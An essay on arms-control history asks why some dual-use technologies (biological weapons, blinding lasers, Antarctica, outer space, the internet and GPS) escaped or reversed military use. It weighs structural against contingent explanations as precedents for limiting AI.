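# Dual-use technologies that escaped or reversed militarization, and why

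## Which cases are compared, and what counts as escaping military use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules on selling such goods abroad, counts software as well as hardware, and the items that need an export permit range from nuclear materials to computers, lasers, telecommunications equipment and navigation systems. Armed forces use most of these items. In a handful of cases, though, governments kept something with an obvious military use out of their arsenals, gave it up after building it, or let civilians take it over. Five of these cases are biological weapons, blinding lasers, Antarctica, outer space, and the internet together with satellite navigation. People who ask whether governments could limit advanced artificial intelligence now look to such cases for precedents.

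One explanation, the structural view, is that military competition and a technology's properties largely decide whether armed forces adopt it, whoever is in charge. The rival explanation, the contingent view, is that particular people, campaigns, moral norms and timing decided outcomes that could have gone otherwise. If the structural view is right, someone who wants to keep a new technology out of military hands should mainly ask how useful it is and how easily rivals can watch each other. Who is pushing for a limit, and when, also matters a great deal if the contingent view is right.

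### Militarization and weaponization

A technology or place is militarized when armed forces start using it for any purpose, including support tasks such as communication and surveillance. A technology is weaponized only when it is turned into a means of attack. A spy satellite that photographs missile sites for a defence ministry is militarized but not weaponized, because it can't destroy anything. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Corona satellites were the first American spy satellites in low orbit, and the main military jobs of satellites include intelligence gathering, reconnaissance, navigation and communication. All of these jobs can support an attack by other forces, but they are not attacks themselves.

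The terms "militarization" and "weaponization" are most established in debates about space. *A Lexicon for Outer Space Security*, a 2023 glossary from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines militarization as any military activity in space, hostile or not, plus anything that supports military operations. It uses weaponization to cover the spread, testing, deployment and use of weapons that are in space or aimed at it. Philps (2016), in *What is more scary than the militarization of space?*, distinguished satellites that support armed forces from satellites that "become actual weapons of war".

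Not everyone accepts the distinction. According to UNIDIR, some states argue that nobody can meaningfully define a space weapon. They have a point, because a satellite that can approach and remove a piece of debris could do the same to a working satellite, and only the operator's intent separates the two acts. (Some writers call such an object "dual-purpose" and keep "dual-use" for objects like navigation satellites that serve soldiers and civilians at once.) Some languages also have a single word for both ideas.

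*We can't ignore the militarization of space* (2024), from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, argues that the old slogan "militarized but not weaponized" has made military use of space look normal and so encouraged the weapons it was meant to keep out. The slogan may have had this political effect, but that is no reason to drop the terms "militarized" and "weaponized", since the argument itself needs both.

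The number of escapes depends on how "escape" is defined. If it means that armed forces make no use of a technology or place at all, none of the five cases qualifies. Antarctica comes closest, but even there *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose. In the other cases, something smaller escaped: one kind of weapon, one place to put it, or the day-to-day running of a network.

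### Four outcomes and five cases

The cases ended in four ways, the first of which is a ban before deployment. States barred blinding lasers before any army had put them into wide service, using the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus and add rules in separate protocols. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a Red Cross lawyer's account, dates the protocol's adoption to 13 October 1995, at a conference in Vienna. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* adds that the Pentagon had announced only the day before that it was cancelling a hand-held laser system for the Army, so this category includes weapons that were already being developed. It also includes Antarctica, because the treaty closed the continent to military bases and weapons tests before any state had stationed substantial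 forces there.

Biological weapons are the case of a government giving up weapons it already had. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, renounced them for the United States and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks. The written order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), also dropped the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and split the subject into two programmes. This separation allowed Nixon to go further on biological weapons than on chemical weapons, which he promised only not to use first. An international ban followed, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page kept by the UN's disarmament office, now lists 189 states as parties.

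Control of the internet moved from the military to civilians. *Birth of the Commercial Internet*, a history by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), begins with a Defense Department experiment that linked four computers in late 1969. The NSF launched its own network for researchers in 1986, which became the country's main backbone, and shut it down in 1995 as commercial services spread. The last formal tie was the US government's contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. It expired on 1 October 2016, as ICANN announced in *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community* (2016).

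The Internet's separation from military use dates from 1983, when the American military moved its operational traffic onto a separate network, MILNET. The later handover of the Internet's address system to a non-profit involved a contract with the Commerce Department, not the armed forces. DW's *Internet address system goes non-profit* (2016) presented that handover as the first time governments had given up control of a means of communication, which may be right, but it doesn't date the end of military control. Satellite navigation is an even weaker example of escape from military use, because the American armed forces still run the Global Positioning System (GPS) and civilians have gained access to it but not control of it.

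Outer space differs from the other cases because a ban on one military use has held while other military uses have grown. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. As the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out, it does not ban nuclear-armed missiles from crossing space on their way to a target. According to UNIDIR, space has filled with satellites for reconnaissance, battlefield targeting, missile warning and military communications, usually without protest from other states.

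These headings overlap. For example, the laser protocol also bans one use and permits others. The table lists the terms of each case, with dates of announcement or signature unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Date | Rule or decision | What it stopped | What it left alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1969; 1972 (in force 1975) | US renunciation; Biological Weapons Convention | The US offensive programme; then, for all parties, developing, making and stockpiling the weapons | Research on defence and immunization; chemical weapons | Nixon; UNODA |
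| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Protocol IV to the CCW | Use and transfer of lasers whose design purpose includes permanently blinding the unaided eye | Lasers against optics and electronic sensors | Laser Focus World |
| Antarctica | 1959 (in force 1961) | Antarctic Treaty | Bases, fortifications, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions | Military staff and equipment for peaceful work; earlier territorial claims | United Nations |
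| Outer space | 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies; bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Missiles in transit; military satellites; by the usual reading, conventional weapons in orbit | Arms Control Association; UNIDIR |
| Internet | 1983; 1995; 2016 | Separate military network; end of the science foundation's backbone; end of the US address contract | Military, then government, running of the shared network | The armed forces' own networks and their use of the internet | NSF; ICANN |
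| Satellite navigation | 2000 | US decision to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal | A deliberate loss of accuracy for civilians | Military operation and military use of GPS | |

Antarctica is included even though it is a place, not a technology. Outer space is also a place, but reaching it requires rockets, and the rules governing it largely concern what those rockets may carry. One reason to include Antarctica is that governments faced a similar choice there. They had to decide whether to bring bases and weapons to a place they could reach, knowing that rivals could reach it too. The other reason is that the Outer Space Treaty drew on the Antarctic Treaty. The history accompanying the official text of the Outer Space Treaty, the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, calls both agreements "nonarmament" treaties and says that the later one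 took concepts and some provisions from the earlier. President Eisenhower had proposed applying the Antarctic principles to space in 1960.

Antarctica provides little evidence about whether a rule survives an improving technology, because a continent doesn't become cheaper and more capable every year the way lasers and satellites do. One treaty also served as a model for the other, so the two are not quite independent evidence.

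### What to ask of each case

The same four questions apply to every case, and the first is how useful planners thought the technology was when they made the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge military value to be the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all. The estimate made at the time matters even if it was wrong, because a general who gives up a weapon he believes is useless has shown no restraint, however formidable it later proves. If planners rated a weapon highly and their government gave it up anyway, a defender of the structural view has to explain why.

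The next points of comparison are who decided and which alternatives were live, meaning that someone with the power to choose them was seriously considering them. A president who can end a programme by announcement is in a very different position from a conference that needs consensus. Individuals can matter more when few people decide and the options are closely matched.

The cases differ widely in how well parties can verify each other's compliance. UNIDIR describes the usual standard for verification as detecting significant violations before they threaten the core security of the other parties. The Antarctic Treaty lets the states that take part in its regular meetings send observers to any station at any time. In 1963, when the UN General Assembly first called for restraint on putting weapons in orbit, there was no inspection scheme. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United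 States accepted this because it thought its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. The Biological Weapons Convention lets parties consult each other and ask the Security Council for an investigation, which is much weaker than a right to inspect laboratories.

Signing an agreement doesn't show that it worked, so the cases also have to be judged by what happened afterward. Scharre and Lamberth treat success as a spectrum, because even the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons have had violators, and some agreements hold only until technology or politics changes. A limit that has held despite a strong temptation to break it is also better evidence of success than one that has never been tested that way.

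### Two problems of method

All five cases were chosen because they ended in some kind of restraint. Even if rivals could easily monitor each other in all five, that would not show that easy monitoring produces restraint, because monitoring might have been just as easy under a dozen bans that collapsed. Studying the successes in more detail would not reveal this. Scharre and Lamberth guard against this problem by also studying failures, such as the early twentieth-century attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and they conclude that arms control is the exception among states. The United States also had a leading part in all five cases, so they are weaker evidence of how other governments behave.

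A second kind of selection works in the opposite direction. Matthijs Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), observes that people remember new weapons and broken treaties but largely forget weapons that nobody built. Few people have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. Most such decisions left no treaty, and some presumably left no public record, so restraint may be more common than it looks. The two distortions don't cancel out, because leaving out failures misleads about the causes of restraint, while overlooking quiet abandonments misleads about how often it happens. In any event, five well-known cases aren't enough to estimate that frequency.

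The other difficulty is the counterfactual. To say that a campaign, a president or a lack of military value caused an outcome is to claim that things would have gone differently without it, and nobody can rerun 1969 to check. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, when a state drops a promising technology because of its risks, its cost or moral objections, later observers often take a shortcut and conclude that it was never viable, since otherwise the state would have raced for it. If this reasoning is applied freely, every weapon a government renounces counts as useless because it was renounced, and the structural view is confirmed regardless of the evidence.

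A rule can also get credit for stopping something that nobody meant to do. According to the U.S. Department of State, the American ambassador said in 1963 that his country had no intention of putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, before the General Assembly called on states to keep them out. His statement doesn't show whether the later treaty changed nothing or committed the United States to an intention that another administration would have dropped.

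Evidence from before the outcome was known can narrow the range of possible explanations: internal assessments, options that officials drafted and rejected, and the conduct of similar states that lacked the same leader or campaign. Motives will often be mixed. Maas finds cases driven by cost, redundancy with other weapons, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic haggling, and a few in which worries about risk, reputation or treaty commitments seem to have been real. For blinding lasers, what the Pentagon wrote about its hand-held system before October 1995 is better evidence than anything its officials said about it once the ban was in place.

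## The structural view: states give up what they do not need and can monitor

A defender of the structural view expects such internal papers to show that when a government gave up a weapon, its planners thought they could manage without it, and that when it limited a weapon they valued, they had some way to check that rivals were doing the same. This expectation rests on an argument about competition, a rule about military usefulness and a theory of what inspectors can see.

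### Selection by competition

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the argument about competition its most general form, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies combine technologies and institutions in many ways, and some combinations make a society richer or stronger in war than its neighbours. The neighbours can copy what works, or refuse and risk losing wars, trade and eventually their independence. Either way, the less competitive arrangement tends to disappear. Over time, the surviving societies end up on a narrow set of technological paths, even if most of the people involved would have preferred another. A ruler can turn down a useful weapon, but on this account the refusal won't last, because a successor will reverse it or a rival will exploit it.

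Dafoe offered this as a mechanism for technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's arguments. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, writes that military historians have largely avoided it but can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, and that soldiers and political leaders often treat technology as transformative. Those beliefs matter to the argument about competition because officials who are convinced that a new weapon will transform war will race for it whether or not it does.

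Whether Dafoe's thesis applies depends mainly on the scale of analysis. Over a century, across a whole system of rival states, there are many occasions for a bad choice to leave a state at a disadvantage. Within one ministry over a few years, there may be none, so individuals and politics explain more.

The early history of the submarine shows the difference. In 1804 the British prime minister, William Pitt, signed a contract with the American inventor Robert Fulton for a way of attacking fleets with underwater bombs. On 15 October 1805 Fulton blew up a brig in front of Pitt and other officials. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and Fulton got no more money. Earl St Vincent had complained that Pitt was encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". Just over a century later, submarines nearly ended Britain's command of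 the seas. The American naval captain J. O. Fisher tells this story in the introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to restrict weapons by international agreement.

In 1805 the outcome depended on one battle and a few men's opinions. Over the next hundred years their decision made little difference, because navies that did not command the seas had good reason to want the weapon. One invention can't prove Fisher's argument that a nation neglects new weapons at its peril, but this one does show how the structural and contingent views can both be right about the same weapon on different timescales.

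The condition about scale also makes the thesis hard to test on recent cases. The Antarctic, space, biological and laser agreements are about thirty to seventy years old. Even if they all hold, a defender of the thesis can still say that competition needs more time, and nobody can refute that yet.

The thesis also leaves room for agreements. A state that gives up a useful weapon alone puts itself at a disadvantage, but if two rivals both give it up and keep their word, neither gains an advantage over the other. A structural explanation of restraint therefore has to cover which weapons a state can give up with little loss, and when it can be confident that its rival has given them up too.

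### Military utility

The oldest explanation for weapons bans is that states give up weapons they don't need. Royse studied the records of the 1899 and 1907 peace conferences at The Hague and found that the delegates had banned no effective weapon. They kept high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes, and condemned expanding bullets and the dropping of explosives from free balloons, which drifted with the wind and were nearly worthless as bombers. By Royse's account, public enthusiasm for peace and disarmament was so strong when the 1899 conference opened that it embarrassed the delegates, yet the conference set no limit on armaments.

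Royse concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (quoted in Crootof 2015). The foreword to his book makes the more careful claim that no power in modern history had voluntarily accepted a curb on an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. This claim allows for limits on useful weapons as long as the owner ends up no worse off. Royse also admitted that the Hague conferences did not prove any absolute formula.

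His examples show that a weapon's usefulness depends on who is using it. In 1856 Britain and France wanted to abolish privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels, and called it barbarous. The United States refused to sign. It had a small navy and regarded privateers as a reserve force, so abolition would have strengthened the countries with large fleets.

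Two legal scholars went over a longer record in 2015 and came to similar conclusions. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, picked out six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

- **Effectiveness** is probably the most important. It can mean reaching enemies who were previously out of reach, as aircraft did, or being able to win a war outright.
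- **Novelty** has a mixed record. States accepted early rules on chemical and biological weapons but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons.
- **Deployment** makes a weapon hard to ban once many armies have it, though they may still accept rules on its use.
- **Medical compatibility** means that field hospitals already know how to treat the wounds. Weapons that cause ordinary trauma have mostly escaped regulation.
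- **Disruptiveness** is a threat to powers whose position depends on older weapons. Those powers often try to outlaw the newcomer and almost always fail.
- **Notoriety** is public disgust, which makes a ban easier and which campaigners can build up deliberately.

Watts expects that any new weapon with a war-winning capacity comparable to that of nuclear weapons would be just as hard to regulate.

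Crootof lists eight features that make a ban more likely to succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, it harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, it is ineffective, and armies have another way to do the same job. The other four concern the politics: the ban is clear and narrow, an earlier rule covers something similar, the public and campaign groups care, and enough states commit themselves, including those that own the weapon. Crootof gives little weight to the claim about suffering because campaigners make it about almost every weapon. Most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon of the time could.

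The point about alternatives improves on Royse's rule. A general values a weapon for how much it adds to the rest of the arsenal, so even a very effective weapon may be expendable if another one does nearly the same work.

Neither list is purely structural, because notoriety, careful drafting and earlier treaties are things people bring about. Watts concedes that political, cultural and religious factors may outweigh a weapon's technical traits, and that timing and even personalities can help or wreck a negotiation. Crootof says that treating each ban as unique is tempting and not inaccurate. Their work supports Royse's rule as a strong tendency, but Royse's foreword makes a stronger claim than that.

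Scholars disagree about whether chemical weapons fit this rule. Watts thinks they do, because they never seemed to offer enough military advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks that they have proved useful in many situations but that the ban on them is still among the most effective in existence, which makes them an exception. Scharre and Lamberth also consider them useful, because the mere threat of gas forces troops into protective gear that makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted.

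Scharre and Lamberth's own evidence suggests a structural answer. They report that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could reply in kind, and that Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrians who had no means of retaliating. If using gas provokes gas attacks on one's own troops, the weapon is worth less than its effect on the enemy suggests. This argument is reasonable, but it stretches "utility" from what a weapon does on the battlefield to everything that follows from using it. If those consequences include public disgrace, the rule can be made to fit any case.

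### Detecting cheating without disclosing secrets

States have also limited weapons they prized, so military utility can't be the whole structural explanation. The naval powers capped their battleships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in the 1970s. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that a government won't sign such an agreement unless it can catch the other side cheating. But the inspections that would catch cheating also show foreigners other things that may help them in a war. An agreement is workable only if it reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much about everything else.

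In their theory, two properties of a technology determine how hard this is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has heavy armour and large guns. A uranium enrichment plant is harder to classify because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

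Germany after the First World War shows how low distinguishability can hinder arms control even when inspectors have access. The Versailles treaty restricted German arms production, and the Allies could send inspectors into about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods, as Vaynman and Volpe recount in an online appendix. The Allied committee told its inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery intended for war material, but they struggled because many machines did both jobs. The firm Rhein-Metall built artillery under the guise of railway work.

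The second property, integration, is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. It determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector who examines one kind of military drone may learn the weak points of other drones that share its parts, and of whatever else is kept at the same base. A visit to a civilian drone factory may expose trade secrets and show how fast the country could expand production in a war. Inspections of nuclear technology reveal less, because it has few uses and is kept in a few isolated places. When West German officials discussed inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage against their nuclear industry but did not mention any security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme.

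Vaynman and Volpe score each property as high or low, which gives four combinations. They call the worst one a "dead zone", because the inspections needed to detect cheating would expose more than either side can accept.

| Technology | Main obstacle | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Little | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970; early satellites and orbital weapons |
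| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Detecting cheating | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Disclosing secrets | Monitoring by each side's own intelligence, or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Both | Dead zone | 5 | Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006 |

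The test of the theory was meant to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution. It includes 24 technologies, some of which changed character over time, making 29 episodes. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 contained no inspections, and the parties relied on their intelligence services to watch each other's shipyards. In the dead zone, attempts at agreement failed for almost every technology.

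This design includes technologies that no agreement ever touched, which deals with one problem of studying only successful limits. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, supporting technologies and means of production, such as semiconductors, railways and GPS. Including them would have made the theory look better, because most would have fallen into the dead zone and no state has signed a treaty to limit them. But states had little to gain from limiting such things, so the absence of a treaty would not show that inspections were the obstacle. As a result, the data don't directly cover satellite navigation, or the internet except as a means of attack, and they don't cover places such as Antarctica.

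The evidence is thinner than the number 29 makes it look, since only two episodes fall into the category with the best prospects. The scores are also the judgements of Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the theory, although they publish their criteria and a case study for each technology. And some awkward results don't count against the theory. Modern biotechnology, for example, is in the dead zone but has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support because its verification is so poor. That makes sense if the theory is about obstacles to a well-designed agreement, but less sense if it is meant to predict whether states will agree at all.

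### Why missile limits failed in 1964 and succeeded in the 1970s

Their most detailed supporting case concerns long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers. American reconnaissance satellites were already flying, and a 1962 intelligence estimate reported that analysts had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities and that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. An analyst could therefore see a rocket on its pad without knowing whether it would carry a satellite or a warhead. The Americans asked to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

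By the early 1970s space launchers and missiles had diverged. The launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads, but still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. From the late 1960s the missiles went into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts easily told the two programmes apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of that decade, American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

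Other explanations are that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given both governments a reason to reduce nuclear risks, and that their forces were roughly equal by the 1970s, so a cap no longer locked in one side's lead. Some scholars credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that all of this helped, but they argue that satellites could already find the launch sites in 1962, and that the analysts of 1971 pointed to physical differences between the rockets rather than better pictures of them.

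This convincingly explains why the Americans dropped their demand for inspections. It explains the timing of the agreements less convincingly, because parity, better satellites and the new silos all arrived within about ten years of each other, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

The silos also suggest that distinguishability depends partly on human choice, not only on nature. Missiles became easier to identify partly because armed forces decided to put them underground. If deployment decisions can make a technology easier to monitor by accident, governments could presumably do the same on purpose, and so help shape the structure themselves.

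Vaynman and Volpe deny that technology determines whether states cooperate. They qualify its effect with "all else being equal", and they suggest that the balance of power and domestic politics could matter most where the technology causes few problems. Some of their wording is stronger, as when they call the obstacles in the dead zone "insurmountable". Taken with their caveat, though, the theory is that a technology's properties widen or narrow the range of workable agreements, and other factors must explain whether governments accept one. This claim is more modest than Dafoe's and compatible with much of the contingent view.

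### What the view predicts for a new case

Someone applying the structural view to a new technology would first ask how highly planners rate it before anyone discusses limiting it, and whether something else in the arsenal could do the same job. If planners rate it low or have a good substitute, a ban should be possible even with weak verification, because a rival who cheated would gain little.

On the structural view, no government will renounce a technology it values highly. At most, governments will accept a cap on numbers or a restriction on where the weapons go. Even this requires that rivals can recognise the military version from outside, or can let inspectors in without revealing much else. A valuable technology would escape such limits entirely if it were used everywhere and its military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to happen with AI.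 They suggest that states could instead make rules about behaviour, since the effects of an attack are easier to observe than the possession of a capability, although a violation would come to light only after the damage was done.

The view also implies that a ban should weaken if the weapon becomes more useful or harder to monitor. Crootof gives the example of bombing from the air, which states were fairly willing to ban when it meant balloons but far less willing to ban once they had aeroplanes. If the view is right, governments in similar positions should also make similar choices, whoever leads them.

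A government that gave up a weapon its own planners rated highly, with no substitute and no way of checking on its rivals, would be strong evidence against the structural view. So would two states that faced the same threats and had the same technology but made opposite choices because they had different leaders, and kept to those choices for decades.

### Whether weapons look useless only after a ban

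All of this assumes that we can judge how useful a weapon was. If weapons count as useless only because states renounced them, the shortcut Maas warned about, then Royse's rule is true by definition. This objection has some force because Watts and Crootof, writing in the same year about the same history, reached opposite conclusions about whether chemical weapons worked.

Bans can change how people describe a weapon. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to explain the prohibition of biological weapons by calling them indiscriminate rather than by citing a treaty. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines likewise gets much of the credit for the growing stigma attached to them. Both examples concern whether a weapon is acceptable, not whether it is effective. But officials could revise their opinion of its effectiveness in the same way, because an army that has destroyed its stocks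 has no reason to keep arguing that it needs them.

The best reply is to rely on what planners wrote before a ban was likely, and the missile case shows that this is possible. The American estimate about shared boosters and launch sites dates from two years before the freeze talks failed, so the difficulty was not an excuse invented afterwards. Staff studies, test reports, war plans and budgets can provide the same kind of evidence about utility.

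Such papers need careful reading, because the people who wrote them had interests too. A service that owns a weapon is likely to overrate it, and officials who know what their leader wants can produce a review that supports that choice. A low rating is most believable when it comes from people who stood to lose money or status by it. Spending is a useful check, since armed forces don't usually pay for years to improve something they consider worthless.

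Even an honest rating of a weapon's military value, made at the right date, can mislead. Watts observes that states are unlikely to develop weapons that obviously violate the principles of the law of war. If moral disapproval kept states from properly developing and testing a weapon, planners could truthfully report that it had little military value. A historian reading their report would then attribute to structure an outcome that a norm had caused.

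## The contingent view: people, moral norms and timing decide

If moral disapproval can stop armies from developing a weapon properly, somebody has to create that disapproval. The contingent view holds that the outcome depends on who does this and when. Its defenders can accept that generals prefer useful weapons. But when governments decide about a new weapon, nobody yet knows how useful it will be, and governments guess differently, so whoever describes it most persuasively may determine the decision. Once a rule exists, lawyers, officers and diplomats get used to it and later governments find it hard to undo, so on this view a small effort at the right time can have effects that last a century.

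### How campaigners make a weapon unacceptable

Political scientists use the term norm entrepreneur for a person, organization or state that campaigns to make a practice unacceptable. One of their main tools is shock, the public outrage when people learn what a weapon does to its victims. Shock draws a wider audience and can show that a weapon breaks existing rules or that those rules are outdated. If the outrage lasts, it becomes stigma, and using the weapon damages a government's reputation.

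Campaigners find it hard to shock people about a weapon that nobody has used. At the 1899 Hague conference, the American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected to a proposed ban on gas shells. Nobody had developed such shells yet, so he argued that nobody could prove they were inhumane. *A matter of time* (Percy and Renic, *International Affairs*, 2025) finds that later campaigners faced the same problem and got around it with analogies. They attached a new prohibition to one that people already accepted, so that the old stigma carried over, which the political scientist Richard Price calls grafting. Opponents of blinding lasers, for instance, compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

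The prohibitions campaigners inherit therefore partly determine what they can achieve. Scharre and Lamberth trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons back to ancient rules against poison. They see no clear reason why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war, and they call the process "not always logical". Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it on enemy soldiers, a strange result of this process that nobody could have predicted from the properties of the gas.

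### The nuclear taboo

Armies can arguably manage without poison or tear gas, but norms may also restrain very useful weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes the best-known case for this in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), where she asks why the United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. She argues that anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear governments and some American officials gradually made first use seem unacceptable for a civilized country. Fear of retaliation, the usual explanation, does not easily account for American restraint while the United States was the only nuclear power, or later when it fought opponents without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

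Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from officials who resented it. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it constrained them.

American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. Korea and Vietnam offered few good targets for atomic bombs, allies objected, and the Soviet Union or China might have widened the war. The taboo may be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's argument suggests. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) describes survey experiments in which Americans' support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when they were told that it would work better than a conventional one. However, the respondents didn't make the decisions that Tannenwald studied.

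Even if Tannenwald is right, the taboo has restrained the use of nuclear weapons, not their possession. Scharre and Lamberth observe that although nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, their military value has prevented worldwide disarmament. The nuclear case therefore suggests that a norm can stop states from using a weapon they value, but it gives much less support to the idea that a norm can persuade them to give it up.

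### Banning a weapon in advance

An advance ban, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, is a rule that states adopt before anyone has used a weapon in war, or used it widely. Percy and Renic studied three attempts: exploding bullets in 1868, bombing from the air from 1899, and blinding lasers in 1995. They accept much of Royse's rule, since they think a ban has the best chance when a weapon seems to have little military value and clearly conflicts with moral and legal norms. But they argue that military utility is a perception, which differs between states and changes over time.

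Britain's attitude to aerial bombing is an example. In 1899 Lord Wolseley urged the British forces to explore dropping bombs from balloons, and Britain refused to ratify a five-year ban on the practice. By 1907 the British government feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, so it supported extending the ban. France, Germany and Italy, which were making progress in aeronautics, opposed an extension, and the ban lapsed. Watts thought that efforts by established powers to ban threatening new weapons almost always fail, but Percy and Renic see them as an opportunity for campaigners, who can recruit the states that expect to lose from a new weapon.

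Timing a rule is difficult because the best arguments for it tend to emerge late. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in which people at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, too many people depend on it. In a 2019 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Renic proposed that the best time to set a rule is when a battle-ready version of a weapon seems imminent, because governments can no longer dismiss the weapon as science fiction and armies don't yet rely on it.

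Such opportunities can also follow a weapon's first use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons that AI researchers draw from nuclear history, describes a brief window in the years just after 1945, when the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, still failed. The review finds that most ambitious proposals fail, even when a new technology has briefly made them politically viable.

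Percy and Renic argue that an early rule can be worth having even if it fails. They would judge it both by whether it controlled the weapon and by what later lawmakers built on it. For example, the 1899 Hague conference banned gas shells, but Germany exploited a loophole in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters, and gas warfare became widespread. States banned the use of gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price argues that the norm survived the war because the 1899 conference had already brought gas under international law. The protocol was only about 350 words long, and governments interpreted it broadly enough to cover new developments for five decades.

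This argument is plausible but hard to test. If any failed rule may lay the foundation for a later success, no failure can count against the argument. Dafoe's thesis is just as hard to refute because its timescale is long. Comparing weapons that had an early, failed rule with similar weapons that had none would help, but three cases are too few for that.

Percy and Renic also claim that states rarely deregulate a weapon once they have regulated it. Recent treaty withdrawals weaken this claim somewhat. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention in March 2025 was the first from any humanitarian arms treaty, and that five European states had left the landmine treaty by February 2026.

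### From exploding bullets to the dum-dum

The rules on bullets are the best example of an early restriction that later expanded. In the 1860s armies had a new bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, which made it useful against ammunition wagons. By 1867 some versions also exploded on softer surfaces, including the human body. The Russian government offered to renounce them if others did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states signed the resulting declaration, which covered explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

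Moral concern was not the only motive. The bullets had some military use, and Russia may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting them widely. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, secured a clause that limited the rule to wars between signatories. This left its troops free to use exploding bullets in the colonies. But the declaration's preamble set out a general principle against unnecessary suffering, which others could apply to weapons the drafters had never seen.

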